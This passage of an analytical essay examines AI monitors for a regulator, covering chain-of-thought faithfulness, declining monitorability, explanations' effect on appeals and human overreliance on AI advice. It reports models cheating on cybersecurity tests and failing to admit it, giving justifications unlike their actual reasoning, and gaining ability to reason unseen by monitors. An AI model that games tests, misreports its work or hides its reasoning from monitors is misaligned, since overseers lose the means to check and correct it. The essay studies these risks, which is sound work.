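Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. So the 25 and 39 per cent probably understate how faithful the reasoning was. They are still a fair guide to what an outside reader would have learned, because a developer who read such reasoning wouldn't have known there was a hint.

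The justification a model gives its readers can also differ from the reasoning that came before it. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. Another model classified the type of argument in the reasoning and in the final justification. A model might, for example, reason from the consequences of an act and then defend its verdict by citing a rule. For every model they could compare, the two types differed in at least 20 per cent of dilemmas.

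They also asked each model the critical questions that its own argument invited, such as whether a cited rule really covers the case. For every model, the answers defending the reasoning scored higher than those defending the justification. Some of the mismatches may be classification errors, since one model did all the classifying. Two of the companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and summaries can be unfaithful too. Still, a regulator that used a language model as its monitor would have good reason to keep the model's reasoning on file with the letter it sends out.

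An inspector could instead ask the prescribing agent whether it removed the order, but its answer would be weak evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated in some of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When the researchers asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Often they also hadn't written any reasoning about the cheating beforehand. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its own monitor may have missed some.

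### Why written reasoning may become less informative

Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI measures this with mathematics problems that a model must solve without showing any steps. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can do this could also score a hospital log without showing any steps, and then write reasons that played no part in the score.

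Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra more than 13,000 tasks with instructions on how its reasoning should look. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of moderate length, it complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In March 2026, models still had poor control over their reasoning, which OpenAI described as good news for monitoring.

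OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces both changes to ordinary ways of improving models. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both give a model more control over its written reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that reading models' reasoning will reveal less as models become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), based on AISI's tests of models before release, and say some of the decline has been faster than they expected.

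AISI still considers monitoring written reasoning useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. Its test of models' control over their reasoning used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out unprompted. Models also have difficulty keeping something out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words.

The decline may also be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and it improved all three. The quantity they reward is *mutual information*,

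I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

which is how much reading the reasoning R reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output Y.

This could help a monitor predict what an agent will do from the agent's reasoning. It is less useful to someone who wants true reasons. Suppose a monitor flags half of the logs in a test, so that the entropy of its output, H(Y), is 1 bit. If it writes "the agent hid an order" whenever it flags a log and "no concern" otherwise, the reasoning removes all uncertainty about the output. The mutual information is then also 1 bit, the highest possible, even if the monitor actually based every score on night work.

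### Entries that anyone can look up

The citing monitor's output contains two kinds of statement. Some are about the log and the hospital's software, such as "At 02:32 the agent removed the first order from the summary." An inspector can check these regardless of how the monitor chose the entry. Others are about the monitor itself, such as "The log scored 0.97 because the agent removed the order," which nobody can check by reading the log.

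The regulator can test the second statement to some extent by restoring the order and scoring the log again. It can't run a similar test on an official, who can't unread the file. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that progress in interpretability and related fields may eventually allow checks on an agency's reasoning that are impossible with human administrators. He presents this as speculative and separates it from reforms he thinks agencies could make with current tools.

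The first kind of statement is usually enough for the suspension itself. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) takes a similar view of chains of thought. It argues that for most practical purposes a monitor needs reasoning that helps it detect misbehaviour, and that nobody has to show first that the reasoning is faithful.

Genuine log entries can still mislead, because a monitor can choose which to show. If an honest agent's log has 4,000 entries and one in 200 looks suspicious out of context, about 20 will look suspicious, and a monitor that has to cite three will be able to. An inspector would learn almost nothing by confirming that those three are in the log. She would need to read the surrounding entries to see whether the cited ones show concealment. The regulator can measure the problem by running the monitor on logs from agents it knows to be honest and seeing how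 damning the citations look.

Faithfulness matters much more when the regulator wants to repair the monitor or check it for bias. Suppose working at night raises an agent's score, and the program then finds real breaches to cite. Each suspension could be justified while agents who work during the day and commit the same breaches go unnoticed. An engineer who trusted the citations would look for faults in how the monitor handles missing orders and would leave the effect of night work uncorrected.

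### Judging the account that someone gives

Some researchers think the worry about faithfulness misunderstands accountability. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) start from Bovens's definition and point out that a forum judges the explanation it hears because it can't observe the actor's thinking. They propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" and its written rationale as its account, without implying that the system is a person or deserves blame. They claim that even a rationale written afterwards can show which norms a model picked up in training.

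Their experiments support that claim for groups of models. They trained some copies of three small models on examples that followed ordinary norms of fairness and other copies on examples that broke those norms, then gave the models dilemmas. In one, an assistant learns that its user is hiding something from a partner, such as an addiction, and must decide whether to reveal it. The copies trained to break norms tended to justify their choices by self-interest, whereas the original models appealed to safety.

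The same experiments show that a single rationale proves little. Some of the retrained models used reassuring phrases such as "setting boundaries" to justify withholding information. Operator instructions could also bring out or suppress the self-interested style. A monitor could therefore give a regulator respectable rationales because its operator instructed it to.

The regulator's signed account is the one that counts in the hospital case, because nobody can fine or dismiss a monitor. The regulator can adopt the three entries as its own grounds and answer for them if they turn out to be false. In its letter, it can state that the agent removed an order and that an automated monitor flagged the log, because it can prove both. It should not add that the monitor flagged the log because of the order unless it has tested that. Where the law gives people a right to know the procedure an organisation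 actually applied, as it does for credit checks in Europe, the organisation must include an explanation, and the law requires that explanation to be faithful.

Leonelli would avoid the problem by fixing the reasoning before there is a score to explain. In his design, a language model fills in a list of facts from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how those facts affect one another's probabilities, then calculates the result. Experts write the network in advance, and an institution approves any change. In the hospital case, the facts might include whether an order is missing from the summary and whether the agent told the physician some other way. The developer could dispute a fact by pointing to the log, or a probability by arguing with the experts.

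The language model would remain opaque, but it would produce only statements that people could check. Leonelli says the least certain part of the design is translating ordinary language into the network's fixed list of facts. So far he has offered the design as a framework, illustrated with a case about welfare benefits. The design would also miss any form of concealment that the experts hadn't thought to list.

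### What explanations do to people who lose

Explanations change how people react to a decision, whether or not they are true. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation.

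On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. By the study's estimate, a feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the effect on trust.

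Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand a decision affecting them. That is a real benefit if the court does respect that need. But a general account of how an AI system works gives almost no evidence about whether the system was right in a particular case, and such an account still reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the more specific account did (0.93). People seem to have responded mainly to getting an explanation at all.

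The study varied the kind of explanation but not its quality. It didn't compare sound explanations with bad ones, or correct rulings with mistaken ones, so its results can't show whether a drop in appeals reflects fairness or pacification. To illustrate with invented appeal rates, suppose a regulator makes 1,000 adverse decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Appeals against correct decisions | Appeals against wrong decisions | Wrong decisions nobody appeals |
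|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (60% of people appeal) | 540 | 60 | 40 |
| Explanation that only reassures (40% appeal) | 360 | 40 | 60 |
| Explanation that reveals errors (30% and 90% appeal) | 270 | 90 | 10 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, from 600 to 400 or 360. A regulator that counted only appeals would consider either one a success, but one leaves 20 more wrong decisions standing than giving no explanation would, and the other leaves 30 fewer. To detect this difference, the regulator would have to reopen a random sample of the unappealed decisions and estimate how many were wrong.

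The participants were also only imagining a loss. A developer whose product is off the market, or a student facing expulsion, has more reason than they did to look for flaws in an explanation. Even in the study, the average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

### What an AI's advice does to the people who check it

Most rules for AI oversight rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes, and experiments have found people bad at this in opposite ways. Buijsman describes a 2023 study in which Schemmer and colleagues asked people whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and paid them more for each correct answer. Participants answered, saw the answer of an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their own. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept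 their own answer 72 per cent of the time, although always following the AI would have made them right 86 per cent of the time.

Buijsman also describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters trusted an AI too much. In the study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI. Those whose AI was 85 per cent accurate did worse overall than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate, because they spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the material. Experience helped recruiters who had the weaker AI but made results worse for those who had the better one.

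*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. The paper recommends that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

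Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Stating the error rate in a monitor's instructions may therefore do little to change how an inspector treats its alarms. Her own experience could have more effect, since people in the same study adjusted after seeing how often the model was right. If misconduct is rare and only 9 per cent of alarms are correct, she may learn from experience to dismiss alarms.

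### Reasons that reviewers can check quickly

These studies mostly gave people a verdict without reasons. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding reasons helps, and found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If the citing monitor's reasons affected an inspector the same way, the inspector would uphold more true alarms and more false ones.

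In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations sometimes do help people reject wrong advice. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check. People also followed wrong advice less when a correct answer paid more. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

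On this account, the citing monitor is better because its claims are quicker to check. An inspector can find the entry for 02:32 in a minute, whereas reading the whole log might take her half an hour. A monitor that wrote three fluent paragraphs about "a pattern consistent with evasion" would give her more to read and no entry to look up. But mazes have one right answer that anyone can see once somebody points it out. Deciding whether a log entry shows concealment sometimes takes judgement, and citing the entry doesn't make that judgement any quicker.

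Some of the newest evidence comes from tests in which the reviewer is an AI model. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors generally caught more misbehaviour when they read an agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, however, a monitor that also read the agent's full reasoning missed considerably more violations. OpenAI, which made both the monitor and the agent, did not explain why. The reasoning may have made acts that looked bad by themselves seem innocent. Models from the same family may also share blind spots, as AISI researchers have warned, which would make the monitor unusually likely to accept the agent's arguments.

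A regulator could run a similar test on its own inspectors with, say, 200 flagged logs, 100 from agents that hid an error and 100 from honest agents. Suppose inspectors who see only the score and the log uphold 90 of the true alarms and dismiss 60 of the false ones. If the monitor's reasons raise those figures to 92 and 85, the reasons help inspectors overturn wrong decisions. If the figures become 96 and 40, the reasons only persuade inspectors to agree with the monitor, and the inspectors are right about 136 logs instead of 150. A regulator that tested its inspectors only on agents that had hidden errors would see an improvement in both cases.

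Inspectors would have to work at their normal pace during the test. The recruiters who did worse with the better AI could have read every file. Someone who knows she is in an experiment may also check entries that she would skip with forty alarms waiting.
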